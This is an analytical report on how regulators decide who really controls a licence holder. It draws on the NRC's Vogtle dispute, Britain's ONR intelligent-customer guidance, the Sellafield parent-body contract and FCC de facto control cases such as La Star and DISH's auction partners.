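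Everyone agreed on the chain of command from the plant up to McDonald, so the question was who was above him. An NRC inspection of the Birmingham office in December 1988 looked at McDonald and the people below him. Darl Hood, a witness for the NRC staff, said the agency did not check how often Georgia Power's executive vice president communicated with its president. He explained that the staff concentrate on the plant and its immediate management, where safety is most directly at stake. This is a reasonable way to inspect a reactor, but it does little to show whether control at the top has moved to another company.

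### Can an organisation chart settle it?

By 1991, Vogtle's safety report listed each of the two most senior nuclear executives as an officer of Georgia Power, Alabama Power and Southern Nuclear. The industry calls this "double-hatting".

Barth presented the dual roles as a way to strengthen the licensee. If the head of an affiliate's nuclear staff is also an officer of the licensee, the licensee's president can give him orders directly instead of relying on a service contract. Maine Yankee and several other plants had officers with dual roles, and the NRC had accepted a similar arrangement when the owner of Three Mile Island formed its own nuclear company. Georgia Power also had a written agreement with McDonald and Hairston that placed them under its "sole supervision, direction and control" while they were on its business.

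Dan Smith, who managed Oglethorpe's dealings with Georgia Power, called it "a very difficult situation" for an executive to work for three companies at once, and questioned whether Dahlberg had direct control over McDonald. The agreement does not fully resolve his concern, because it depends on an executive always knowing which company he is acting for. If Vogtle and a plant in Alabama both needed the same specialist during an outage, McDonald would be deciding for both utilities at once, and each president could claim to be his only boss.

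Georgia Power produced an organisation chart on which McDonald reported to Dahlberg. In *Georgia Power Company versus U.S. Department of Labor*, Siler (2002) wrote for a federal appeals court that "an organizational chart proves nothing" and that this one would not have satisfied a federal regulator. The court was reviewing Hobby's dismissal, so it did not have to decide who controlled the plant.

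Siler may have overestimated the regulator. In September 1994 Hood and a colleague visited Vogtle and the Birmingham office to check whether the chart in the safety report was accurate. They interviewed managers and the NRC's resident inspectors, and confirmed that the posts existed, that all but one were filled, and that the reporting lines matched the chart. This was better than just reading the chart, but the visit took place almost six years after the project began and relied largely on managers describing their own jobs.

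Proving that Farley did not control Vogtle does not prove that Dahlberg did. Siler thought that Hobby's memo could reasonably be read as evidence that McDonald was running the project without oversight from Georgia Power. Under the test that the NRC later adopted, that arrangement would probably not have counted as a transfer, because McDonald was himself an officer of the licensee, but it could have affected safety in much the same way.

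The best evidence on Dahlberg's power comes from two disagreements. When officers across the group differed over performance standards that Georgia's utility regulator had proposed, Dahlberg got his way. But McDonald obstructed Hobby's office, which Dahlberg had created, for months without any apparent consequence. Barth dismissed both episodes because neither concerned the operation of the reactors. That objection is fair, but the episodes are better evidence of who could overrule whom than the chart is.

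### Walling off a part-owner

With foreign owners, the NRC has settled in advance who may make safety decisions. One of its two conditions for AmerGen, the half-British licensee of Three Mile Island Unit 1, reserved those decisions to PECO, which prevented British Energy from using its half of the company to block or direct them. The other, a citizenship rule, limited whom PECO could appoint. An inspector can check both fairly easily by looking at who made a decision, which company that person represented and that person's citizenship. At Vogtle, by comparison, NRC staff had to reconstruct years of working relationships from testimony.

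Such a wall still has weak points. A US citizen might be loyal to a foreign shareholder who could help his career. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a safety decision. For example, if AmerGen's owners had to agree on its budget, British Energy could have held up a repair by refusing the money, without making any decision labelled as safety. The NRC notes that the problem at AmerGen disappeared when Exelon became its sole owner.

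A later dispute, over two planned reactors at the South Texas Project, was mainly about foreign money. Toshiba, the Japanese manufacturer, owned only about a tenth of the company developing them, Nuclear Innovation North America, but had become its main source of funds. The NRC staff concluded that this put the company under foreign control. In April 2014 a licensing board disagreed and found that the company's safeguards were sufficient. Both had looked at the same ownership and loans, so they differed mainly over how much power a lender has.

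Congress relaxed the law in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The NRC can now license companies with owners from most OECD countries or from India if it finds that the licence would not endanger national security or public health and safety. So a British half-owner would probably no longer be an obstacle in itself, although the NRC could still attach conditions.

These safeguards come more from concern about nationality than from a general theory of control. Southern Company owned all of Georgia Power and Southern Nuclear and gave guidance on their budgets, yet the NRC saw no need to restrict its involvement in either company.

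### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector should look first for disagreements between the companies, such as a case where the licensee's president wanted a reactor shut down, or a repair done sooner, and the shared executives or the parent did not. When the licensee and its affiliate agree, the plant will do the same thing whichever of them is in charge. If there are no disagreements in several years, the companies may get on well, or the licensee may have stopped objecting.

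The inspector also has to examine whom the senior executives answer to. At Vogtle, an inspector would have needed to collect diaries, call records and memos to compare McDonald's contact with Dahlberg and with Farley. The inspector would also have needed to ask who set McDonald's pay and who could dismiss him from each of his posts. Frequent contact with Farley would not have proved that Farley was in control, but almost no contact with Dahlberg would have been a bad sign.

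Records made at the time are more reliable than recollections. Mosbaugh secretly recorded conversations at the plant in 1990 and gave 277 tapes to NRC investigators, who kept 76. Parts of them were inaudible, and the parties could not agree on transcripts, but the tapes helped settle a dispute over whether Hairston, a senior officer, had taken part in a conference call about a report on the diesel generators. He had, but he joined after people below him had decided how to present the numbers, which an organization chart could not have shown.

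Few employees will go as far as Mosbaugh did, and Hobby's treatment would discourage them. Hobby's supervisor rated his work "commendable" in December 1988. In November 1989, after the memo, the company's top executives rated him as having no further potential, and Georgia Power abolished his job three months later. The Secretary of Labor found that the company had retaliated against him. The law protected Hobby because his concern was reasonable, whether or not he was right about who controlled the plant. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Decision and Order on Damages* (2001) ordered the company to reinstate him with back pay and $250,000 in compensation. The appeals court upheld this in 2002, twelve years after he lost his job.

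A co-owner can be a safer source, since the operator cannot fire it. Smith was questioning the reporting lines at Vogtle before Hobby wrote his memo, and he formally asked for an organisation chart of the SONOPCO project at a joint committee meeting that April. Oglethorpe was negotiating contracts with Georgia Power at the time, so it also had a commercial motive, which an inspector would have to allow for. But it had about $4 billion invested in the plants and good reason to want to know who was running them.

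## Can a licensee stay in control if its contractors know the plant better than it does?

A licensee can pass the American test of final authority without employing anyone who would notice a contractor's mistake. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also considers what the licensee knows. A chief engineer who has the authority to reject a contractor's report but can't understand it will nearly always accept it, so in practice the contractor makes the decision.

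ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is the main guidance for British inspectors on this subject. It lists several accidents and near misses that decisions about contractors directly contributed to, including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

### What the licensee has to know

A licensee is the *controlling mind* of its site if it directs the work there itself, without undue interference from its parent companies or their owners. ONR expects a licence applicant to confirm this in a document about how it will manage safety. Under ONR's *Function and Content of a Safety Management Prospectus* (2022), inspectors should also consider whether a parent's business aims might conflict with the licensee's. Whether interference is "undue" is a matter of judgement, since any owner will have some influence over budgets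 and the choice of directors.

*Core safety capability* is the knowledge, experience and staff that a licensee keeps in-house to control and oversee nuclear safety at all times. It includes managers and operators as well as engineers.

An *intelligent customer* can tell when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it and judge the result. The term applies to the licensee as a whole, although particular people hold the role for particular contracts. ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and expects directors to have some training for that role.

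The *design authority* is the part of the licensee that understands the plant's design and keeps that design safe as the plant changes. Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), it should be independent of the people who run the plant and should report to the board. It can reject a proposed design change and recommend that the plant stop operating, though the guide does not give it the power to order a shutdown. Its staff should know why the design is as it is, which research and calculations support it, and what the designers assumed about how people would operate the plant.

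ONR's guides are advice to inspectors, but much of their legal force comes from licence condition 36. It requires a licensee to provide enough money and people to operate safely, and to control any change to its organisation that may affect safety. Licensees list the posts and skills they need in a "nuclear baseline". The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) advises them to describe a fully capable organisation, not the smallest one that could run the plant or shut it down.

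If a licensee wants to contract out a major part of its technical work, ONR expects it to assess the effect on safety and share the assessment. The industry guide warns against "salami-slicing", in which a company divides a large change into small ones that hide its scale. It also cites Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where workers died in a fire and explosion after the company moved key experts away without thinking enough about the consequences.

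### Seven principles

The 2024 guide has seven principles, each with questions for inspectors.

| The licensee should | What an inspector might ask |
|---|---|
| Keep a core safety capability | Can it justify the size of this capability, and does the board monitor it? |
| Stay accountable for all work and in control of it | Can it make informed and timely safety decisions of its own? |
| Have a policy on what to do in-house and what to buy | What would it do if a contractor with scarce skills left? |
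| Be an intelligent customer for any contracted work that may affect nuclear safety | How did it write the specification, compare the bids and judge the result? |
| Hire only competent contractors | Do the subcontractors meet the same standards? |
| Make sure that contractors' staff understand how their work affects safety | Has anybody checked that they understand the risks and rules? |
| Check that the work is good enough in practice | Does the amount of checking reflect the hazard and the contractor's record? |

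The second principle calls for timely decisions, whereas the American notice sets no time limit for reversing a contractor's decision.

The fourth principle is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork. The inspector asks how the licensee knew it needed outside help, why it chose this contractor, how it monitored the effect on safety and how it decided the work was good enough. The licensee can't answer these questions by producing a contract, though a well-prepared manager could probably repeat the contractor's answers to some of them. The licensee should also be able to lead the safety argument in front of the regulator.

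Another question in the guide, and one whose answer is harder to rehearse, is whether the licensee can show that it identified and acted on any unsafe or poor work by a contractor. A licensee that has sent work back for good technical reasons has demonstrated its knowledge. If it has never done so, its contractors may be excellent, or it may be unable to recognize poor work.

### Whose staff count as the licensee's own?

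ONR considers direct employment the most secure source of core safety capability, but does not insist on it. Embedded contractors can count towards that capability if they have gone through the licensee's training and competence checks and work to its procedures. They then need no more supervision than an employee would, and can act as the intelligent customer for other contractors' work.

Staff on secondment from a parent company can count too. The licensee must then have formal arrangements that stop them returning to the parent, singly or as a group, unless the licensee has provided for continuity. Otherwise the parent could remove much of the licensee's knowledge in a week, perhaps during a dispute.

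This rule addresses the risk that secondees will leave, but not the risk that they will stay loyal to the parent. ONR's definition of a contractor excludes people formally seconded from a parent, so the rules on supervising contractors do not cover them. The main protection against divided loyalty is therefore the requirement that the licensee be the controlling mind.

ONR asks the licensee to justify its balance of direct employees and contractors but sets no minimum share of direct employees. The industry guide is a little stricter and calls for enough direct employees to sustain the design authority and intelligent customer roles. Under the guide, the nuclear baseline can exclude specialists on short contracts, such as people who maintain cranes or write safety cases at busy times, but it must include somebody who can judge their work.

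A licensee can never count the reactor's designer as in-house. ONR uses the term "Responsible Designer" for a company, often the original designer, that has a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of parts of the plant. While a new reactor is being planned, the designer may hold most of the knowledge. ONR accepts this but expects the licensee to plan how it will acquire what it needs, so that its own capability grows and the designer's role shrinks as the project approaches operation.

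The distinction probably reflects whom each party answers to, and not only expertise, since an embedded contractor may know less about the reactor than its designer does. The embedded contractor works within the licensee's organisation, while the designer has its own managers and a reputation to protect, and may be slow to admit a flaw in its product. (A company that hosts an AI model it did not build depends on the developer in a similar way.) ONR therefore wants the design authority to stand between the designer and the plant's operators, so that the two cannot agree on changes without it. The licensee should also plan for the designer's insolvency or takeover.

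The design authority guide lists the ability to reproduce a design calculation among the things a design authority needs, but a footnote says that a close contract with the Responsible Designer will normally provide this. So a licensee may rely on a contractor for some of its deepest knowledge, provided that it can understand the answers it gets.

Britain makes an exception for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads. Their design authority is a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence, and the licensee's job is to "co-operate intelligently" with it. A separate defence regulator oversees the design, which partly makes up for what the licensee lacks.

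### When a contractor writes the safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a plant is safe to operate. ONR illustrates what an intelligent customer does with a safety case written by a contractor. To take an invented example, suppose a licensee wants to add more containers of radioactive waste to an existing store. The waste gives off heat, so the licensee hires a specialist firm to show that the store would stay cool enough if its fans failed.

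| Stage | What the licensee must be able to do | What it may leave to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Decide which failures to cover and what temperature is acceptable | Suggest methods |
| Collecting data | Confirm how much heat the waste gives off and that the drawings match the building | List the data it needs |
| Calculating | Understand the method and its limits | Build and run the computer model |
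| Judging the result | Question the assumptions, work out what the change means for the rest of the site, and accept or reject the report | Write the report and correct it |
| Facing the regulator | Lead the presentation of the argument | Help with detailed questions |

The licensee does not need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. Suppose a contractor's model assumes that every container in a store gives off the average amount of heat, but the hottest ones stand together in one corner. The contractor may have no reason to know this. An engineer who works at the store could spot the mistake without being able to build the model, but only if someone has explained the assumption and the engineer has time to think about it.

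A licensee without such an engineer could pay a second firm to check the first, and ONR allows outside experts to help with accepting work. This might catch errors in the calculation, but the second firm would probably rely on the licensee for the same facts about the store. If the two firms disagreed, the licensee would have to decide which was right.

### A private parent for Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, is the UK's largest and most hazardous nuclear site. In 2005 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body, took ownership of the site and adopted a "parent body" model for all its sites. A site company would hold the licence and do the work, and a private parent would own the site company for a fixed period and improve its management. *Managing risk reduction at Sellafield* (2012), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes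 the arrangement there. In November 2008 the NDA transferred ownership of the site company, Sellafield Limited, for up to 17 years to Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of the engineering companies URS, AMEC and AREVA. The NDA reimbursed Sellafield Limited's allowable costs, which were £1.6 billion in 2011-12, and paid it fees that went to the consortium as dividends.

Nuclear Management Partners told Parliament in written evidence in December 2013 that Sellafield Limited held the licence and was responsible for safety and all operations. But Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium, held all of the company's shares, and its secondees filled key management posts, mostly on the executive team. Under ONR's current guide, which is much more recent than the contract, such secondees could count towards core safety capability. An inspector worried about the consortium's influence would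 therefore have to rely on the vaguer rule against undue interference.

As Sellafield's new owner, the consortium offered experience from other nuclear sites and large projects, partly through specialists its member companies lent to the site, rather than knowledge of the plant itself. The NDA's competition had given bidders documents but no chance to inspect the site. After the consortium took over, its review team found more than 4,700 conditions or gaps that needed attention.

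It is hard to tell how much this expertise helped. The consortium's chairman, Tom Zarges, credited AREVA specialists with a significant improvement at the plant that turns liquid waste into glass, and hoped the plant would meet that year's target. The plant achieved just over half of its target for 2013-14, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015).

Sellafield Limited was a weak customer for large projects. Zarges explained that BNFL, the state-owned company that previously ran the site, had managed projects well in the 1980s and early 1990s. It had since built nothing as complex, and it sold its project services division before the consortium arrived. But the problem may be older. Between 1994 and 2008, the site's operator spent about £528 million on a plant to treat waste from one of the old facilities, then found that the design could not deal with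 the waste safely, which an intelligent customer should discover before construction starts.

Something similar happened with evaporator D, a plant for concentrating liquid waste. In 2009 the NDA let construction begin before engineers had resolved the design. The estimated cost rose from £397 million to £641 million by 2012. Zarges blamed an overcomplicated seismic design, materials that did not meet the specification, and inaccurate reports from the contractor and the site. He pointed out that Sellafield had placed the major contracts before the consortium took over, but a good customer should catch most of these problems early.

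The NDA also had trouble judging Sellafield Limited's work. It owned 19 sites and had 276 permanent staff, while Sellafield Limited alone had 9,231. Until mid-2011 the NDA did not collect enough reliable information about projects to intervene in time, and it had no robust benchmarks for judging whether the company's plans were ambitious enough. The NDA was not the licensee, so ONR's rules on core safety capability did not apply to it in the same way, but it approved the plans and paid for them.

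### Why the contract ended

The NDA decided in September 2013 to keep the consortium for a second five-year term. The same month, the accountants KPMG completed a critical review for the NDA. The review found potential conflicts of interest when Sellafield Limited bought services from the consortium's companies, according to a passage that the MP Tom Greatrex read out in the Commons. The consortium replied that its people had no influence over procurement and that its members received only about 3% of Sellafield Limited's spending on suppliers. An executive on loan from AMEC would still be in an awkward position if he had to reject AMEC's work.

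In February 2014 the Public Accounts Committee's *Sellafield contract extended despite spiralling costs and poor performance* criticised the extension. BBC News' *Sellafield £70bn clean-up costs 'astonishing', MPs say* reported that the committee called on the NDA to end the contract if performance did not improve. The NDA began a review the next month and announced in January 2015 that it would take Sellafield Limited back. By the end of the first term, the NDA had paid £237 million in fees. Ending the contract cost only about £430,000, so the exit fee did not prevent the NDA from doing so.

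Ed Davey, the energy secretary, told the Commons that the reason for the change was that the model did not suit Sellafield, not performance, which had improved (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 13th January 2015*, 2015). The NDA could specify the work and write a contract for it at simpler sites, such as Dounreay in Scotland, but nobody knew enough about some of the waste at Sellafield to do so there.

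Davey may have been tactful because the consortium would be running the site for about another 15 months. The NDA's reasons for the change included simpler lines of accountability, better-aligned incentives and longer-lasting leadership. Sellafield Limited had had four managing directors in five years, although two left because of illness and the third had been deputy from the start. The consortium's secondees stayed an average of two and a half to three years on a site that the NDA hoped to clear by 2120.

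Davey's claim that the model worked elsewhere soon looked doubtful. Another consortium, Cavendish Fluor Partnership, won a £6.1 billion contract in September 2014 to manage 12 redundant sites, and the NDA ended it nine years early. But *NDA mismanaged Magnox contract, report says* (World Nuclear News) shows that MPs blamed the NDA and central government. The case is better evidence about how the NDA performed as a customer than about whether private parent companies took safety decisions away from licensees.

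### Was it a failure of cost or of safety?

The clearest failures were in cost and schedule. Between May 2011 and March 2012, 12 of the 14 major projects completed less work than planned, and the total cost estimate for all 14 rose by £0.9 billion. Sellafield Limited bore little of the risk because the NDA reimbursed its costs. It lost some fees, but the NDA's extra costs were far larger.

Neither Davey nor the NDA cited an accident or a licence breach as a reason for ending the contract. The consortium claimed that the site had achieved its best ever industrial safety record, and the NDA's targets for 2014-15 included maintaining "very good safety performance", which suggests that the NDA broadly agreed. However, industrial safety mostly concerns injuries at work, and a site can have few of those while still having dangerous waste in decaying buildings.

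Delays at Sellafield are therefore a safety problem as well as a financial one. In its 2014 plan, the company pushed back the dates for emptying two old silos by 10 and 14 years, to 2033 and 2050. Zarges wrote that the storage conditions were no immediate threat while people actively managed them, but posed "intolerable risk over time". The previous plan, from 2011, had already missed legally binding timetables for reducing the hazards, although the regulators acknowledged its dates were more realistic.

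The consortium was not responsible for all of this delay. The buildings were old and poorly documented, and some dates moved because Sellafield Limited had learned more about the waste. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority said that costs and schedules had grown mainly because technical understanding had improved. The audit reports show no clear sign that the consortium overrode the licensee on safety, but the auditors were examining money and projects and might have missed it.

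Sellafield moved to direct ownership by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) in 2016. The auditors later estimated that this was saving about £170 million a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sellafield not “achieving value for money,” according to U.K. watchdog*. They also found signs of a poor performance culture and tensions between Sellafield, the NDA and the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

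Removing the private parent did not give the licensee the knowledge it lacked. A later parliamentary report found that Sellafield had paused the refurbishment of a laboratory partly because it did not understand the condition of its laboratories, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*. With no outside owner running the company by then, Sellafield presumably had more control over its decisions than before, but it still knew too little about its laboratories to be a good customer for that work.

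### Is it wasteful to pay for the same expertise twice?

A licensee that hires specialists and also employs people to check their work seems to be paying twice. The expense is harder to justify at a small site. The industry guide also mentions a national skills shortage, so a licensee that recruits an engineer may be taking one from its contractor.

Under ONR's guide, licensees may take a "graded approach", with closer oversight of the work that matters most for nuclear safety. They can supervise a contractor less if its own checks are good. They need people who can understand and challenge an analysis, but this usually takes fewer specialists than doing the analysis.

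A contractor's knowledge also overlaps with the licensee's less than the objection implies. In the waste store example, the contractor knew how to model heat and the licensee's engineer knew where the hot containers were, so neither could have replaced the other.

Sellafield provides some evidence that lacking expertise can cost a licensee more than hiring it. Its operator spent £528 million on an unusable plant, enough to pay for many engineers. But the operator already employed thousands of people, so a large workforce does not guarantee the right knowledge. The £170 million annual saving does not prove that hiring experts saves money either, because it came from a change of ownership.

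For some equipment, the manufacturer may employ the only people who fully understand it, and no reasonable budget would change that. The licensee can then ask for contingency plans and a second opinion, but part of its judgement will rest on trust. A reactor licensee can also keep the plant shut until it gets answers to its questions, which takes less knowledge than approving a restart. Sellafield's managers could not wait in the same way, because the waste in the old silos remains dangerous even when nobody is working on it.

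## What happens when the contract says one thing and daily practice another?

A licensee can have the right to overrule its contractor, and staff who know when to do so, and still leave every decision to the contractor. American telecommunications law has had a test for this since 1963. The test is meant to keep someone accountable for each piece of the radio spectrum, not to prevent physical accidents. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses companies to use the spectrum, has applied it in contested cases, and the courts have not always accepted the result.

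Section 310(d) of the Communications Act forbids a company to transfer a station licence, or any rights under it, without applying to the FCC. The FCC must find that the transfer serves the public interest. The courts apply this rule to both *de jure* and *de facto* control. *De jure* control, or legal control, usually means owning more than half of a company's voting shares. A minority investor or a hired manager can have *de facto* control, which is control exercised in practice.

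### Six questions about control

The FCC determines who has de facto control by asking six questions from a 1963 decision, *Intermountain Microwave*. Sentelle (1994) quoted them in a federal appeals court opinion, *Telephone and Data Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

1. "Does the licensee have unfettered use of all facilities and equipment?" Being able to visit the equipment is not obviously enough.
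2. "Who controls daily operations?" The licensee must do more than approve large expenses and stay in touch with the manager.
3. Who "determines and carries out the policy decisions", including applications to the FCC? Decisions about lawsuits and about the general manager's appointment and pay also count.
4. "Who is in charge of employment, supervision, and dismissal of personnel?" This concerns the people who operate the facilities.
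5. Who is in charge of paying "financing obligations", including operating expenses? A company that supplies nearly all the money can limit what the licensee is able to do.
6. "Who receives monies and profits from the operation of the facilities?" The NRC's 22 areas include nothing like this.

The FCC weighs the answers together, and no fixed number of them settles the matter.

### A committee that hardly met

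The FCC's *La Star Cellular Telephone Company* (1992) is the clearest example of daily practice outweighing formal arrangements. La Star was a joint venture that wanted a cellular licence near New Orleans, on frequencies the FCC had reserved for companies controlled by a local landline telephone company. SJI, an affiliate of such a company, owned 51% of La Star and could fill three of the five seats on its management committee. A partner from outside the area owned the other 49%.

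United States Cellular bought the 49% share in 1987. The joint venture agreement required the committee to meet at least once a quarter, but it met only once after the purchase. United States Cellular's staff prepared La Star's budget, tax returns and proposed prices, and kept its accounts in Chicago. SJI's president did not know who had calculated the prices or how. When the tax authorities asked SJI about a missing return, SJI passed the question on to United States Cellular.

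La Star argued that SJI had only delegated routine work, which the FCC allows if the licensee really sets the policies. In an earlier case, a Texas broadcaster had kept control because its board minutes recorded the policies it had adopted, and the company running the station had carried them out. La Star had no such minutes. It also argued that United States Cellular had never forced SJI to do anything, but the FCC answered that SJI was so passive that force was unnecessary. Evidence of orders therefore matters less under this test than it did in the dispute over Vogtle.

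SJI began keeping the accounts and sharing the costs only after the FCC opened an inquiry into who controlled La Star. The FCC gave these changes little weight, since a company could otherwise ignore the rule until somebody complained. The FCC could also compare La Star with another licence application, which SJI had made by itself and for which it had chosen its own lawyers, engineers and bank.

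La Star had not yet built a network, so the FCC judged how the partners had handled an application. SJI might have become more active once it had a business to run, as La Star claimed it would, but nothing in SJI's conduct before the inquiry supported this.

### Ellis Thompson's network in Atlantic City

In 1986 Ellis Thompson entered an FCC lottery for the right to build a cellular network in Atlantic City, New Jersey, and won. He had agreed with about a hundred other entrants that the winner would keep 50.01% and the losers would share the rest. Amcell, a cellular company, bought up many of the losers' shares. It then signed a contract with Thompson to build the network and run it for at least ten years.

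Telephone and Data Systems, which had an option to buy Thompson's share, complained that Amcell was in control. It was objecting to much the same thing that its own subsidiary, United States Cellular, had done in Louisiana. The FCC rejected the complaint in 1992, the same year it ruled against La Star.

The FCC relied heavily on what Thompson was entitled to do. Amcell owned the switch that ran the network and had joined the network to its own system in Delaware. The FCC found that Thompson had "unfettered access" to the equipment and visited it regularly. Sentelle asked whether the FCC thought access and use were the same. On daily operations, the FCC noted that Thompson approved the budget, received reports and kept in contact with Amcell's managers. But Thompson lived across the country in Washington State and had admitted he was not actively involved in day-to-day management.

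The FCC was satisfied on policy because Thompson took part in major decisions and met with Amcell every quarter, although the question is who makes and carries out the decisions. Thompson also had no power to hire, dismiss or supervise the people who ran his network. The FCC replied that he could dismiss Amcell itself for cause, but Sentelle did not accept that this limited right put him in charge of personnel.

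The court set aside the FCC's decision. A year earlier, the FCC had ruled against another inexperienced lottery winner, Brian O'Neill, who had kept similar rights on paper and rarely visited his system. Judge Sentelle concluded that the FCC had replaced a test of actual control with one of control "in principle" without explaining why.

The reasoning the court rejected resembles the NRC's test, which an unused right to overrule can satisfy. The court said only that the FCC had to choose one version and justify the choice, not that such a test would be unlawful.

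The FCC then ordered a hearing. According to the FCC (1995), the evidence that Amcell might be the real applicant included its position as the likely buyer, its control over some of the litigation, and the fact that Thompson had received no profits. The hearing ended in a summary decision, listed in the FCC's *Ellis Thompson Corporation*. *SNR Wireless Licenseco, LLC v. FCC* (Pillard, 2017) quoted its observation that a cellular network is far more complex than the simple microwave systems the FCC had in mind in 1963. The FCC therefore applied the six questions loosely enough to let newcomers take expert help. This was sensible, because almost no small company could have built a cellular network without such help, but it made the test harder to predict.

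### DISH and its two small partners

In late 2014 the FCC began an auction of more than 1,600 spectrum licences, with a 25% discount for companies whose annual revenue averaged no more than $15 million. The FCC counts the revenue of anyone who controls the bidder toward that limit, because otherwise a large company could set up a small one to collect the discount.

SNR Wireless was 14 days old and Northstar Wireless eight days old at the application deadline. DISH, a large telecommunications company, indirectly owned 85% of each and supplied about 98% of the money for their winning bids. Together they won 702 licences for $13.3 billion and asked for discounts worth $3.3 billion. The FCC refused in August 2015 because it found that DISH, with annual revenue of more than $13 billion, controlled them both.

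Neither company had a network, so the FCC had little daily practice to examine. Instead, it compared the contracts' general promises of independence with their detailed terms. Pillard, writing for the appeals court in 2017, found this comparison reasonable. The companies amended the agreements in 2018, and Millett (2022) reviewed the amended versions in *Northstar Wireless, LLC v. FCC*.

| Question | Original agreements | After the 2018 amendments |
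|---|---|---|
| Facilities | The companies had "unfettered use" on paper, but could offer only services compatible with DISH's, which DISH had not yet chosen | The FCC had no remaining objection |
| Daily operations | DISH managed nearly everything, and replacing it would have been slow and very expensive | The management contracts ended, but the FCC still had some doubts |
| Policy | DISH decided on the technology, the building timetable and the bidding strategy | DISH had fewer vetoes, but gained one over leasing out the licences |
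| Personnel | The companies had "ultimate control" on paper, but could pay nobody over $200,000 a year without DISH's permission | The FCC had no remaining objection |
| Payment | The companies could borrow only $25 million from anyone else | DISH capped its own lending and could block other significant loans |
| Profits | The companies had to repay billions to DISH first | Each still owed DISH $500 million, plus dividends on billions in preferred shares |

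DISH could also influence the companies' future without giving orders. At the end of the fifth year, each company had a 30-day window to make DISH buy it out, with a guaranteed return and no remaining debt. If it let the window pass, it would soon owe billions that it had almost no prospect of earning. The FCC's rules also let a small company sell to a large one without a penalty after five years. In 1994, the FCC had described a nearly identical scheme as a possible loss of control.

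The best evidence from conduct came from the auction. SNR had to pay $11 million for withdrawing a bid that had been winning for 161 rounds. In the next round, Northstar became the leading bidder for the same licence at a price $11 million lower. SNR's other owners lost money on this, while DISH broke even. The companies had broken no bidding rule, but the episode is hard to explain unless both were working for DISH.

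The companies could not afford all the licences at full price, so they paid for some and defaulted on the rest. They made interim penalty payments of $182 million and $334 million.

In 2017 the court agreed that DISH was in control, but it sent the case back because the FCC had not clearly warned the companies that they would get no chance to amend their agreements. FCC staff had earlier approved discounts for other small companies whose investors had extensive powers. The staff gave no reasons for those approvals, and DISH had borrowed clauses from the deals. The court held that the approvals did not bind the Commission but had added to the uncertainty.

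In November 2020 the FCC again refused to give Northstar and SNR the discounts. The companies could now hire whom they liked, but building a national network costs billions, and DISH could stop them from borrowing the money or earning it by leasing out spectrum. The FCC called their new rights "mere fig leaves". It also noted that both companies had cut their debts to DISH to exactly $500 million, although Northstar had borrowed almost $2 billion more than SNR.

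Millett upheld the decision in June 2022. The FCC had mistakenly described the companies as bound by business plans that had lapsed, but she found that this one error did not affect the outcome. By then SNR's shareholders had exercised their right to sell to DISH, and DISH had bought nearly all of Northstar's common shares. The FCC had predicted this, though losing the discounts may also have made independence less attractive.

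### The looser standard for leased spectrum

In May 2003, before the DISH case, the FCC replaced the six questions with a new standard for licensees that lease their spectrum to somebody else. It kept the six questions for other purposes, including auction discounts.

The 1963 test suited a licensee that ran its own station. If another company built a network on the licensee's unused frequencies, that company would own the equipment, hire the staff and collect the revenue, so the licensee would fail nearly every question. The FCC (2003) argued that the test kept spectrum idle and that nothing in the Communications Act required licensees to control the facilities. It also hoped that leasing would help small and rural companies get spectrum. *Joint Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell and Commissioner Kevin J. Martin* called the old standard "anachronistic".

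Under the new standard, a licensee keeps de facto control of leased spectrum if it makes sure that the lessee obeys the FCC's rules and handles all dealings with the FCC about the spectrum's use. It needs a reasonable working knowledge of the lessee's activities and equipment that affect compliance, and it must be able to inspect the lessee's operations and end the lease if the lessee breaks the rules. It must also resolve interference and check that the lessee follows the safety guidelines on human exposure to radio waves, one of the few physical safety requirements in this area of law. The licensee must actually oversee the lessee and enforce the terms, not just write these duties into the contract.

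A licensee that keeps control under a lease needs no prior consent from the FCC. It only has to notify the FCC, which can investigate later and end the lease. If the licensee would rather hand over control, it can apply for consent through a faster procedure than usual, and the lessee then becomes mainly responsible for compliance.

One commissioner, Copps, thought the change illegal. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, he liked many of the policies but pointed out that the Act covers "any rights" under a licence, which surely include using the spectrum from day to day. The majority replied that, on his reading, a mobile phone company would be transferring rights every time a customer made a call. Copps answered that a restaurant owner gives up no control by serving lunch, but does by leasing the building to another company. Adelstein, in *Separate Statement of Commissioner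 Jonathan S. Adelstein*, thought the order struck the right balance.

Copps's reading of the Act's wording is more convincing than the majority's, though the majority's policy was reasonable. Its main drawback was that another company could take over the daily use of a licence without the FCC first finding that this served the public interest. The licensee also no longer had to be able to run a network itself, since it needed to know only enough to check on someone who could. That may be enough for spectrum, but ONR would expect a nuclear licensee to know much more.

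### One lease under both standards

Imagine two companies, Larkfield Wireless and Tern Mobile. Larkfield holds a licence for a rural region but has never built anything there. It leases the spectrum to Tern for eight years at a fixed rent. Larkfield employs one radio engineer, who checks Tern's power levels every month and visits its transmitters.

| Term or practice | In control under the six questions | In control under the leasing standard |
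|---|---|---|
| Tern owns the transmitters, and Larkfield can inspect them at any time | Tern | Larkfield |
| Tern runs the network, and Larkfield's engineer monitors it | Tern | Larkfield |
| Tern chooses the services and prices, and Larkfield makes the FCC filings about the spectrum | Mostly Tern | Larkfield |
| Tern hires and dismisses the staff | Tern | Not relevant |
| Tern pays the operating costs and keeps the revenue | Tern | Not relevant |
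| Larkfield can end the lease if Tern breaks the FCC's rules | Little help to Larkfield | Larkfield |

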